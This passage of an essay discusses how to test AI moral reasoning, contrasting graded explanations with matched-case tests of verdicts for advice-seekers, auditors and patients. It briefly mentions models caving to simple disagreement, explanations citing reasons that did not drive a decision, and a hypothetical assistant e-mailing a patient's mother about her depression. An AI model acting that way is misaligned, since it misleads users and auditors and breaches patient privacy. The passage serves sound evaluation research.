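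Most of these tests use matched cases and vary the protocol, and none requires anyone to grade an explanation. A model that passed would be giving verdicts that depend on the right considerations, which is most of what competence means here. It might still describe those considerations badly when asked, just as many people who judged Evan and Dennis differently could not say why.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* tests a model's explanation by identifying the type of argument it makes and asking the critical questions that apply to that type. The theory is that a facsimile of moral reasoning should fail when someone challenges its individual steps. This should expose shallow arguments, but a model may be able to defend an argument that wasn't the reason for its judgment. MoReBench's experts could presumably have defended the conclusions they were assigned at random,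 as a good lawyer could. A model may also abandon a reason it did act on, since models in *Aligning to Illusions* readily gave in to simple disagreement.

Developers may care more about conduct than about either kind of test. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to show skill and judgment in real decisions. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in its ethical practice. Anthropic also wants Claude to reason with nuance when values conflict, so it doesn't treat reasons as unimportant. But a model could write an excellent essay on medical confidentiality and then, as a hospital's assistant, e-mail a patient's mother about the patient's depression. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't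 predict whether it will act on them.

### When a good reason is enough

A good reason is usually enough for advice that a person can assess. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his sister that her husband has been gambling, and it replies that she is about to sign a joint mortgage and needs to know. He can check whether she is about to sign and decide how much that matters without knowing how the model arrived at its advice.

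The reasons a model leaves out are harder for him to assess. If the model recommended telling her because he seemed to want to, the reasons it gave might all be sound, but it might not mention that the husband has already promised to tell her himself. A rubric can help because it lists what a good answer should mention. Graded explanations would be a reasonable basis for choosing between chatbots for this purpose, provided that the graders know the subject and that people weigh the reasons instead of just following the advice.

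An auditor, by contrast, needs an explanation that names the actual cause of a model's decision. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help decide who gets an organ transplant, and the auditor wants to know whether it puts disabled patients lower on the list. An explanation that cites only medical urgency might earn full marks whether or not disability affected the ranking. Better evidence would come from changing only the patient's disability status in many cases and comparing the rankings.

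It is possible to predict a model's conduct without knowing the true cause of its verdicts, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. If the cases change, for example because a hospital that uses the model starts treating children, a developer needs to know what the verdicts depend on to predict what will happen.

A patient whom the model ranks low needs an explanation that is both accurate and good. If the explanation gives a good reason that played no part in the decision, she may use her appeal to dispute her test results when the model ranked her low because of her age. With only the true cause, she would know why she was refused but not whether the refusal was justified.

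Snoswell and colleagues also hope to use grading in training. They suggest collecting many examples of good moral reasoning, teaching a model to recognise it, and then rewarding other models for producing it. Models trained this way would probably write better moral arguments, which would help people who want advice. To find out whether the models also made better decisions, developers would have to compare their verdicts on matched cases before and after training.
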